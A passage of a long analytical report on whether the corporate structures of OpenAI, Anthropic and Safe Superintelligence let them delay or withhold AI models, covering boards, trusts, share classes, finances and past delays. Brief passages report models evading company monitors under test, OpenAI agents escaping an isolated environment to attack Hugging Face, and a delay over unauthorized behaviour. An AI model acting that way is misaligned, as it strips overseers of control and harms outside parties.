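| GPT-4 | About 7 months, August 2022 to March 2023 | Safety testing and further training |
| A model with downloadable weights | About 8 weeks, June to August 2025 | More safety tests, at least for the second postponement |
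| GPT-6 Astra | 27 days, August to September 2026 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date when announced in September 2026 | Risk of unauthorized actions |

GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs of text, is the clearest case of a product withheld by choice. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the earlier ones. But OpenAI had planned to release GPT-2 for free, so it lost no sales by waiting.

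OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4, a commercial product, in August 2022 and says it then spent six months making the model safer and more reliable. Some of that work also made GPT-4 easier to sell, so the delay was partly because the product wasn't ready. Microsoft put an early version into its Bing search engine in February 2023, about five weeks before the official release. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, the product that made it famous, in November 2022 with an older model. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that the board learned about the launch from Twitter. The board had full legal control of OpenAI, but it evidently did not decide whether to release ChatGPT.

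Altman twice postponed OpenAI's 2025 open-source model. Weights that anyone can download cannot be recalled, which is a good reason for extra testing. But the earlier postponement may have been to improve the model, since he had hinted in June at something "unexpected and quite amazing" connected with it, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

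In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards for a model at that level during development, not just before release. OpenAI tightened security around the model and tested its safeguards more heavily. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading lab to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

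OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, by which time the model's Critical rating was definite. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra was better behaved and harder to misuse than its predecessor. It also reported that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to try. The framework required OpenAI to add safeguards before selling the model, but it did not keep a finished model off the market for long.

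### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the charity's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

The staff had no votes either, but they had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. If an employee planned to sell $2 million of shares, and the dismissal cut the chance of the sale from 95 to 30 percent, the employee's expected proceeds would fall by 0.65 × $2 million, or $1.3 million. Bringing Altman back was the most obvious way to save the sale.

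Employees who resigned would have damaged a company whose shares they owned, so a threat to leave would normally have been weak. Microsoft made the threat credible by hiring Altman and offering OpenAI's staff jobs at matching pay. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's existing technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that it could carry on if OpenAI disappeared. The board had the residual rights that Grossman and Hart describe, but Microsoft could use the existing models without the board's consent, and the people able to build the next ones were ready to leave.

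Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The share sale later went ahead. Many employees were no doubt loyal to Altman, or thought the board had handled the dismissal badly and explained it worse. These motives cannot be separated from the employees' financial interest, because both gave them reason to want him back.

An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the chief executive's dismissal, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review for the new board in 2024, and OpenAI published only a summary. If the finding is right, the directors were not trying to delay a product, so the episode does not show how the staff would have reacted to a delay. It does show that the board could not enforce its most basic control right, the right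 to replace the chief executive. A chief executive who overrode a delay would have had good reason to doubt that the directors could replace him.

### Money that depended on a new structure

Investors later made their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its structure. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 it announced a round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese company SoftBank. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

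The second half of the SoftBank money was in effect a tranche, but it depended on changing who would profit from OpenAI rather than on a scientific result or a product. The charity's directors could still refuse the change, though this might have cost the company $20 billion, about 150 times what donors had given OpenAI in total, at a time when it was buying as much computing power as it could. Their legal right to refuse therefore gave OpenAI little protection, because it could not afford to lose the money.

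The attorneys general did not need SoftBank's money, so they were free to bargain. They could also threaten a court case that might have lasted past SoftBank's year-end deadline. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28.

OpenAI lost one protection that it had once described as central. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the charity could have decided not to sell AGI at all. This was the charity's clearest right to withhold the product it existed to build, and it gave that right up in October 2025, when new terms gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's models, including any AGI, until 2032. According to Transformer, an independent panel must also now verify any announcement that OpenAI has reached AGI.

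### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, and in return the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring. The California Attorney General (2025) set out the conditions in a memorandum. Either side can enforce it in the Superior Court in San Francisco, and it ends only if both agree in writing.

The foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or most of its assets, issue more Class N shares, or give other shareholders a vote in electing directors. The foundation must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a weakening of its own rights.

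When making safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is much stricter than the balancing that PBC law requires. In the earlier example with a rival, directors who gave the public harm half weight still released the product. Directors who may not count the stockholders' money would not have that reason to release it. They could still argue that a useful product benefits humanity, or that the mission needs the revenue, so commercial considerations could still influence their decisions.

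The foundation's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to controlling what OpenAI releases. The company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security matters. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.

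The committee's 2024 set-up already allowed it, along with the full board, to delay a release, according to The Decoder. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. The main gain was that the attorneys general, and not only the stockholders, could act as enforcers. They represent the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, and could in principle go to court if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

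The conditions still leave important terms vague. OpenAI has not published the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. In their commentary *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions". Somebody has to notice and object if managers treat a release as an ordinary business matter.

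Shareholders can also remove directors, a power that the memorandum's account of Class N shares leaves out. Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate of incorporation that a two-thirds vote can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation would still choose the replacements. In October 2025 it owned 26 percent of the shares, so if it had opposed a removal, about 90 percent of the other shares would have had to vote in favor. Microsoft owned 27 percent, so the remaining shareholders, with 47 percent, could not have overruled the foundation without Microsoft. The two-thirds threshold is a reasonable defense against a few angry investors, but it would weaken if the foundation sold its shares.

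### Nine directors with two jobs

The foundation is supposed to oversee the company, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, counts only two of the foundation's 11 directors who do not. The other nine must serve the mission as foundation directors but weigh shareholders' interests as company directors, except on safety and security issues. The memorandum requires annual training on these duties.

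In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both its foundation and its company. In September Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on human feedback, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee. He may observe meetings of the company's board but has no vote there. His appointment met the requirement for a second foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline.

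In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Few companies appoint a director who says this publicly on his first day. He cannot outvote the nine, but his seat gives him information and a public reputation that would make his resignation damaging to OpenAI.

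The *Report Card* credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It lists business dealings between OpenAI and companies in which OpenAI's leaders hold stakes. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the agreement. D'Angelo was on the safety committee when Kolter became its chair. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been in talks to sell electricity to OpenAI. None of this proves that anyone approved an unsafe model, but a larger OpenAI would buy more chips and power, which could benefit these companies and their shareholders.

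The assessment is less reliable on staffing. It lists adequate staff for the safety committee among the memorandum's requirements, but the memorandum only requires the company to supply resources that the foundation reasonably needs. It also states as fact that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported this, but OpenAI disputes it and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

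### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

No public evidence shows that the committee has ever halted a release or demanded changes to one. When O'Brien asked Kolter in 2025 whether it had, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Kolter did say that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision. So a release normally goes ahead once one of them approves it, unless the committee steps in. The committee's contractual approval right might work like the FDA's, blocking a release until the committee approves it, but the published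 rules do not make clear whether silence counts as approval.

The committee could have shown its power when OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The company held the model back on September 28, 2026, a week after pausing training of its most advanced models. Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the delay to researchers' concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorized behavior. The report does not mention the committee. The committee may have pressed for the delay in private, or managers may have acted because they knew it could. Either kind of influence would be useful, but outsiders cannot check whether it occurred, so by the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, the committee's power to stop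 a release is still a claim.

The delay might owe more to outside pressure than to OpenAI's structure. In July the company's AI agents had escaped from an isolated computing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When the delay came, California's attorney general was investigating, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The attack happened during development, so a check that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of building and testing models internally are growing. The committee's remit covers development, but its most clearly stated power is over releases.

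Part-time directors also depend on staff to tell them what is going wrong. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the committee. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press and say they shared information with outside organizations only as their jobs required. They warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of the dispute, and OpenAI may have had reasons they do not accept. But if they are right that colleagues are afraid to speak, the committee will hear about fewer problems from staff.

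They also mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing the development of advanced AI. In 2023, nearly all the staff had threatened to leave unless the board reinstated their chief executive. Employees who own shares do not always want faster development, and a committee that stopped a model in 2026 might have found more support among them than the board did in 2023.

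### The lawsuit and the stock market

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued over its move away from its original charitable form. A jury rejected his $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict removed a threat to the restructuring but did not settle whether the new safeguards work. Documents from the case supplied much of the evidence about Altman's outside investments.

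OpenAI has filed initial papers for a stock market listing that Bracy says could value it at up to $1 trillion. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July the company was considering a listing as soon as 2027. Bracy's coalition of more than 50 organizations has asked the securities regulator to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI explains the risks of its structure to investors. The California Attorney General has also confirmed to the coalition that his office is investigating the company.

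A listing would not take away the foundation's Class N shares, and Bracy notes that the foundation could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still choose the directors. That is a risk for investors, because the people in control would have no money in the company. Selling the stake would appeal to anyone who wants OpenAI to be able to wait, since the foundation would no longer lose money from a delay. But the foundation would also lose its votes against removing directors. On the October 2025 figures, shareholders other than Microsoft would then own 73 percent, enough to dismiss up to a third of the board each year.

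## Can a trust and founder votes let Anthropic hold back a model?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company funded by investors, not a charity. A trust with no claim on profits chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and the company's seven co-founders control nearly all other votes. Unlike OpenAI's foundation, the trust would lose no money if delaying a model made the company less valuable.

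### What PBC law leaves out

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose stated purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors may therefore delay a profitable model, but they don't have to. People harmed by a release cannot sue the directors, because only stockholders can. Anthropic created the trust partly because PBC status neither makes directors answerable to the public nor gives them an incentive to serve it.

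Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made it much easier for a stockholder to sue, because $2 million of stock is now enough. The company sold its shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press, so $2 million would have bought about 24,100 of roughly 17 billion shares. A campaign group worried about AI or an investor angry about a delay could afford that, but either would probably lose because the law leaves the directors so much freedom.

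Anthropic plans to publish an assessment of its public benefit every year, which is more often than the law requires. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with commentary from the trust, but the company wrote both the criteria and the assessment. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that the mission "needs machinery".

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic set out its structure in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026. Only Class A shares were for sale.

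| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
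| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats and can remove the directors it appoints, as Stokel-Walker explains. The founders' vote decides the other three. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. They can sell their shares, or sue if they own enough, but they cannot vote out directors who delay a model.

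The founders' majority is also hard to reduce. Anthropic can issue any number of Class A shares without lowering the 50.1 percent, whereas a drug company's founders may lose control by selling new shares. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, that vote divides in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders could decide the result. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Class A holders would then presumably take over the founders' right to elect three directors. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would still choose the other four.

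Anthropic says trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In October, four of the five seats were filled: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

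### Who can overrule the trust

The rules for weakening the trust have changed over time, and some were still secret shortly before the listing. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, records that from November 2025 one way to change the trust's powers in the company's charter required 85 percent of the votes. According to a Harvard paper described in Fortune (2026), a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. In the paper's assessment, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, but neither company has resolved the conflict between mission and profit.

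Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found nothing in the new version that let other shareholders override the trust. The writer concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by October 7. A separate voting agreement, also private, might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

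The listing introduced the employees' Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that these would break ties in votes on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, Anthropic's staff could use their votes to help do so, much as OpenAI's staff helped overrule their board in 2023 by threatening to leave.

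This makes the trust a better defense against outside investors than against the people who run the company. If the founders and employees wanted to wait, outside investors could not force them to release a model. If the trust wanted to wait but the founders and employees did not, they might be able to override it, and they have large shareholdings to protect. But many of them joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and some would probably support a delay even against their financial interests.

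### Who decides on a release

No public document clearly gives the trust the power to approve or stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressly tells investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for managers to defer even to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

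Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether to go ahead, then shared their decision with the board and the trust before doing so. The trustees had advance notice but no veto. According to loops, the charter also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This appears to mean giving the model itself to someone else, which Anthropic doesn't do when it sells access to Claude.

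Trustees who objected to a release would have to work through the directors. They could try to persuade the four they had chosen, who could together outvote the other three. If persuasion failed, the trustees could replace those four, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive or order him to wait. This might take weeks, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. The directors would also have to keep the support of enough staff, which OpenAI's board failed to do in 2023.

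The trust has had four directors on the board only briefly. It gained a majority on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and by October 7 the trust had not filled his seat. That left six directors, three of whom the trust had chosen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so during those months the trust's directors could not have stopped a release that he and the other directors wanted, even by voting together.

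Anthropic can also change the policy that tells managers when to stop. Parallax, an anonymous and therefore weak source, describes a revision made on February 24, 2026. The old version required Anthropic to stop if it could not meet its safety conditions. Under the new one, Anthropic would stop only if it was both leading the AI race and facing a material risk of catastrophe. Parallax reports that Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change internally, saying the strict rule had pressured teams to play down what their models could do. That is a serious argument, because a rule that relies on honest measurements can fail if it gives people a reason to distort them. But the change also left more to the judgment of the people in charge.

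### What Anthropic has held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research first. It began to offer Claude more widely once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

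Anthropic could wait because investors' money meant it did not need sales in 2022. That April it announced that it had raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The delay may have lost the company its best chance to lead the consumer market, and that loss would have fallen on its founders, staff and early investors. Nobody can say how large it was, since an earlier Claude might not have become as popular as ChatGPT. The delay did not ruin Anthropic, whose revenue reached $17 billion in a single quarter four years later.

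On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. If a general release would have raised second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion by 10 percent, the restriction cost about $1.2 billion in sales, less than 1 percent of the cash Anthropic had that autumn. The true figure could be smaller, because selling one model widely could have meant selling less of another if computing power was short. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, so it may have been short in the spring as well.

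Investors and employees with shares bore the lost revenue. Customers outside the partner group went without the model, including some that might have used it to find flaws in their own software. The wider public may have gained from the head start. Anthropic says in its *Public Benefit Report* that cyberdefenders using Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them.

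By November Anthropic had found a way to give up much less revenue. It sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all customers, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is for approved organizations in those fields. The company still withholds some of what the model can do, but no longer has to withhold the whole product. This is probably easier to keep up for years than a complete delay, if the safeguards work.

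The trust's majority on the board explains neither delay. The trust did not exist in 2022, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a week before Narasimhan joined the board and gave the trust that majority. The trustees may have given advice in 2026, but the founders and managers were evidently willing to hold back a model without being forced. That is to their credit, but it does not show what would happen if they changed their minds. The government's order in June to withdraw two models is not evidence either way, since Anthropic had already released them.

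### Cash, commitments and a slower quarter

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic's third-quarter results suggest how pressure to release might build. Revenue growth fell from almost 150 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's amended prospectus that it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also emphasizes the slowdown and the return to a loss.

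*Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a summary by the investment firm AdValorem, gives the figures from November. The commitments are much larger than the loss and exceed Mowshowitz's October count.

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash on hand, October 2026 | 131 |
| Money Anthropic expected to keep from its November share sales | About 117 |
| Revenue, third quarter | 17.0 |
| Payments due in the year from October 1, 2026 | 69.8 |
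| All purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing | 895.4 |
| Part of these that Anthropic can end, or that depends on conditions | 213.8 |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

The payments due in the first year are slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing for sales to cover computing, salaries and its other expenses. It expects nearly half of the $895.4 billion to come due before the end of 2030.

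Anthropic's cash and the November money come to about $248 billion. If it stopped all sales, that would last roughly two and a half years, before counting salaries. It would have $178 billion left after the first year's payments, and computing would then cost about $114 billion a year if the payments up to 2030 were evenly spaced. Anthropic might make the money last longer by cancelling some contracts or reselling capacity, but few people would lend to a company in that position.

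Holding back one model is far cheaper. If a new model would raise revenue by 20 percent, a three-month delay would cost about $3.4 billion at the third quarter's rate, or 1.4 percent of the $248 billion. Anthropic can afford that, and could probably afford a year's delay unless customers moved to a competitor and did not come back. The commitments matter more to decisions made long before a release, because a company that has ordered this much computing power has already planned to sell better models.

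### What the listing does to staff and founders

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance. New shareholders can't apply that pressure by voting, but they can lower the share price by selling, which hurts Anthropic's decision-makers.

Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price. If news of a delay cut the price by 10 percent, each would lose about $2 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so $1.6 billion of that loss would come out of future gifts and $400 million out of the founder's own wealth. The pledge weakens the selfish reason to release a model quickly but leaves a charitable one, much like that of OpenAI's foundation. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million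 shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, and would lose $7 billion from the same fall.

Employees may feel a fall in the share price more directly. An employee with 50,000 shares would lose $415,000. In Stein's model of shortsighted managers, shortsightedness depends on how much stock people expect to sell soon. An employee about to sell shares to buy a house can't ignore a bad month the way a founder who plans to hold for decades can. A listing also makes it easier for employees to sell. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they would lose no money if the share price fell. This is the best reason to give them the final decision on a release, which Anthropic has not done.

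### Does revenue pay for safety?

Anthropic argues in *Core Views on AI Safety* that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, so an organization that cares about safety has to be able to build them. Building them now costs far more than donors could pay, so revenue from one model pays for research on the next. A company that gave up too many sales would lose both the means to do this research and its influence over how others behave.

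The first part of this argument is sound, as OpenAI's early trouble with donations suggests. But the argument includes no stopping point, because each new model needs more safety research, which needs more revenue, which needs another model. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's main plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he notes that Anthropic would support slowing frontier AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort. However, a prospectus is written for investors, and a company's lawyers have good reason to make the company sound like an ordinary business.

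Critics of the trust answer that it should not get credit for restraint it has never had to impose. As far as outsiders know, the trustees have never removed a director or objected to a release. They may never have had reason to, since the founders held back both models themselves. The trust would face a harder test if Amodei wanted to sell a model and the trustees did not. To stop him, they would need all four of their board seats filled by directors willing to overrule him, and employees would have to stay at the company.

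## Can an AI lab refuse to sell anything until its research is done?

Anthropic argues that it has to sell models to pay for safety research, but Safe Superintelligence (SSI) set out to do the research without selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded the company in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. Two and a half years later, SSI still had no product or revenue, and investors had given it billions of dollars.

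### One goal and one product

On its website, Safe Superintelligence promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people. It expects no distraction from "product cycles" and describes its work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would do nothing else until it had built that product. A few months later, Gross, its first chief executive, told Reuters that he expected the company to spend a couple of years on research before selling anything.

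SSI promised only to stay out of the market while it develops its AI, not to develop it slowly. It says on the same web page that it plans to advance AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them.

SSI's intended product, superintelligence, isn't ready, so its position is closer to a fusion company's than to Anthropic's in April 2026, when Anthropic held back a finished model. But an unfinished fusion reactor generates no electricity, while an AI lab usually trains working models on the way to its goal and could sell them. If SSI has such a model, it is choosing to withhold a product. Outsiders can't tell whether it has one, because the company has published no models or research papers.

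### Three rounds of funding

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, according to press reports | Not disclosed |

These figures come from *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, which warns that many online profiles of SSI contradict one another. The last amount, $5 billion, is the least certain. Nvidia, the chip maker that made the investment, called it "substantial" without giving a figure, and Verdict attributes the number to Bloomberg.

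If the valuations include the new money, SSI was worth $5 billion after the first round and $30 billion just before the second, so the early investors' shares rose sixfold on paper in seven months. Like Helion's backers, these investors could profit by selling their shares to somebody more optimistic, even if SSI never sold a product.

### What the investors bought

A share in SSI is mainly a bet on a very large success. For an investor who bought at the $32 billion valuation to earn an expected 25 percent a year for five years, the company's expected value at the end would have to be about $98 billion. If SSI had a 10 percent chance of success and was otherwise worthless, it would have to be worth about $980 billion if it succeeded, before allowing for dilution from new shares. That is less than Anthropic's value of roughly $1.4 trillion at its offer price. The investment could therefore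 make sense to someone who thought SSI would probably fail, but not to someone who put its chance of success at only 1 percent.

Investors had little except Sutskever's record by which to judge that chance. He helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously, and later worked on OpenAI's GPT models. Gross's move to Meta in the summer of 2025 made it clearer how much the money depended on Sutskever in particular. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) notes that Gross was chief executive at the time. Sutskever took over the job, Levy became president, and SSI's largest investment came a year later. SSI would presumably have found it much harder to survive Sutskever's own departure.

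Investors might also recover some money if the company is sold. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, before hiring Gross, but Sutskever refused. Venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before the founders receive anything. SSI has not published its terms, but if its investors have that right and the company sold for $10 billion, they could take the first $8 billion.

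SSI's investors would get less from a sale of the staff alone. SSI has about 50 employees, so its $32 billion valuation works out to $640 million per person. Even if a buyer paid each of them the $100 million signing bonus that Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff, the total would be $5 billion, and that money would go to the employees. Meta hired Gross without buying SSI, and other companies could hire his former colleagues the same way.

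Having no sales may have helped SSI raise money. Once it has revenue, investors can compare that revenue with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and a modest first product might make SSI's $32 billion valuation look too high. Stein joked that investors in start-ups don't worry about earnings until they turn positive, and the same reasoning applies to SSI's revenue. SSI's owners therefore have a financial reason to delay selling a product, but only while new investors are willing to buy in without sales figures to judge the company by.

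Sutskever gave a more practical defense in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that labs with products spend much of their computing power on serving customers, and that many of their staff work on sales and product features. SSI could put nearly all of its money into research, so the gap in research budgets was smaller than the gap in total funding. This is plausible, but a successful product also brings in money for future research.

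### Nvidia's money and Nvidia's chips

The July 2026 deal gave SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. Nvidia (2026) said that this access and its investment would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI expected the increase within twelve months and said it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling".

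The deal may have shortened the time SSI can go without raising more money. SSI doesn't publish its spending, but if it had been paying $300 million a year for computing, the $3 billion from its first two rounds would have covered ten years. Ten times the computing at the same price would cost $3 billion a year, and the whole $8 billion would cover less than three years. If the new chips did the same work at half the price, it would cover a little over five. Salaries and past spending would reduce all of these figures. A lab can therefore get more money and still have to return to investors sooner if it moves from small experiments to large ones.

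Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI is likely to repay Nvidia's investment by buying its processors. Until that deal, SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025, citing one person, that Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, had both bought stakes in SSI. A supplier can be more patient than a venture fund because it earns money from a lab's computing long before the lab has customers, though it would sell far more chips to a lab with a popular product.

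Nvidia invested after getting what it called "rare access" to SSI's research. Such access can reassure an investor without a release, which fits the evidence that managers can take more risks when an owner understands their work. It is much less useful to the public. FutureSearch points out that Nvidia's praise came from a commercial partner and investor and couldn't replace an independent assessment.

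### Who could order SSI to release something?

SSI's leaders and main investors are known, but almost nothing is public about who controls the company. Neither its website nor Nvidia's announcement names the directors, describes the voting rights, or mentions a charity, a trust or public benefit status. A private company does not have to disclose these things publicly.

The funding rounds allow a rough guess at ownership. The first investors would have bought 20 percent of the company and the second group 6.25 percent. If Nvidia invested $5 billion at the old $32 billion valuation, it would have received 13.5 percent. After dilution of the earlier stakes, these investors would together own about 35 percent, or less if Nvidia invested at a higher valuation. The founders and staff could then outvote them if every share had one vote.

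That would not settle who controls the company, because venture investors often negotiate board seats and the right to veto a sale or a new issue of shares. It isn't known whether SSI's investors did so, or whether Nvidia's money arrives in tranches, as Helion's was supposed to. The founders may also have given themselves extra votes. SSI's business model may protect it from commercial pressure, as the company claims, but SSI has not described anything that would keep that protection in place if Sutskever changed his mind or lost control.

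### Second thoughts and an August rumor

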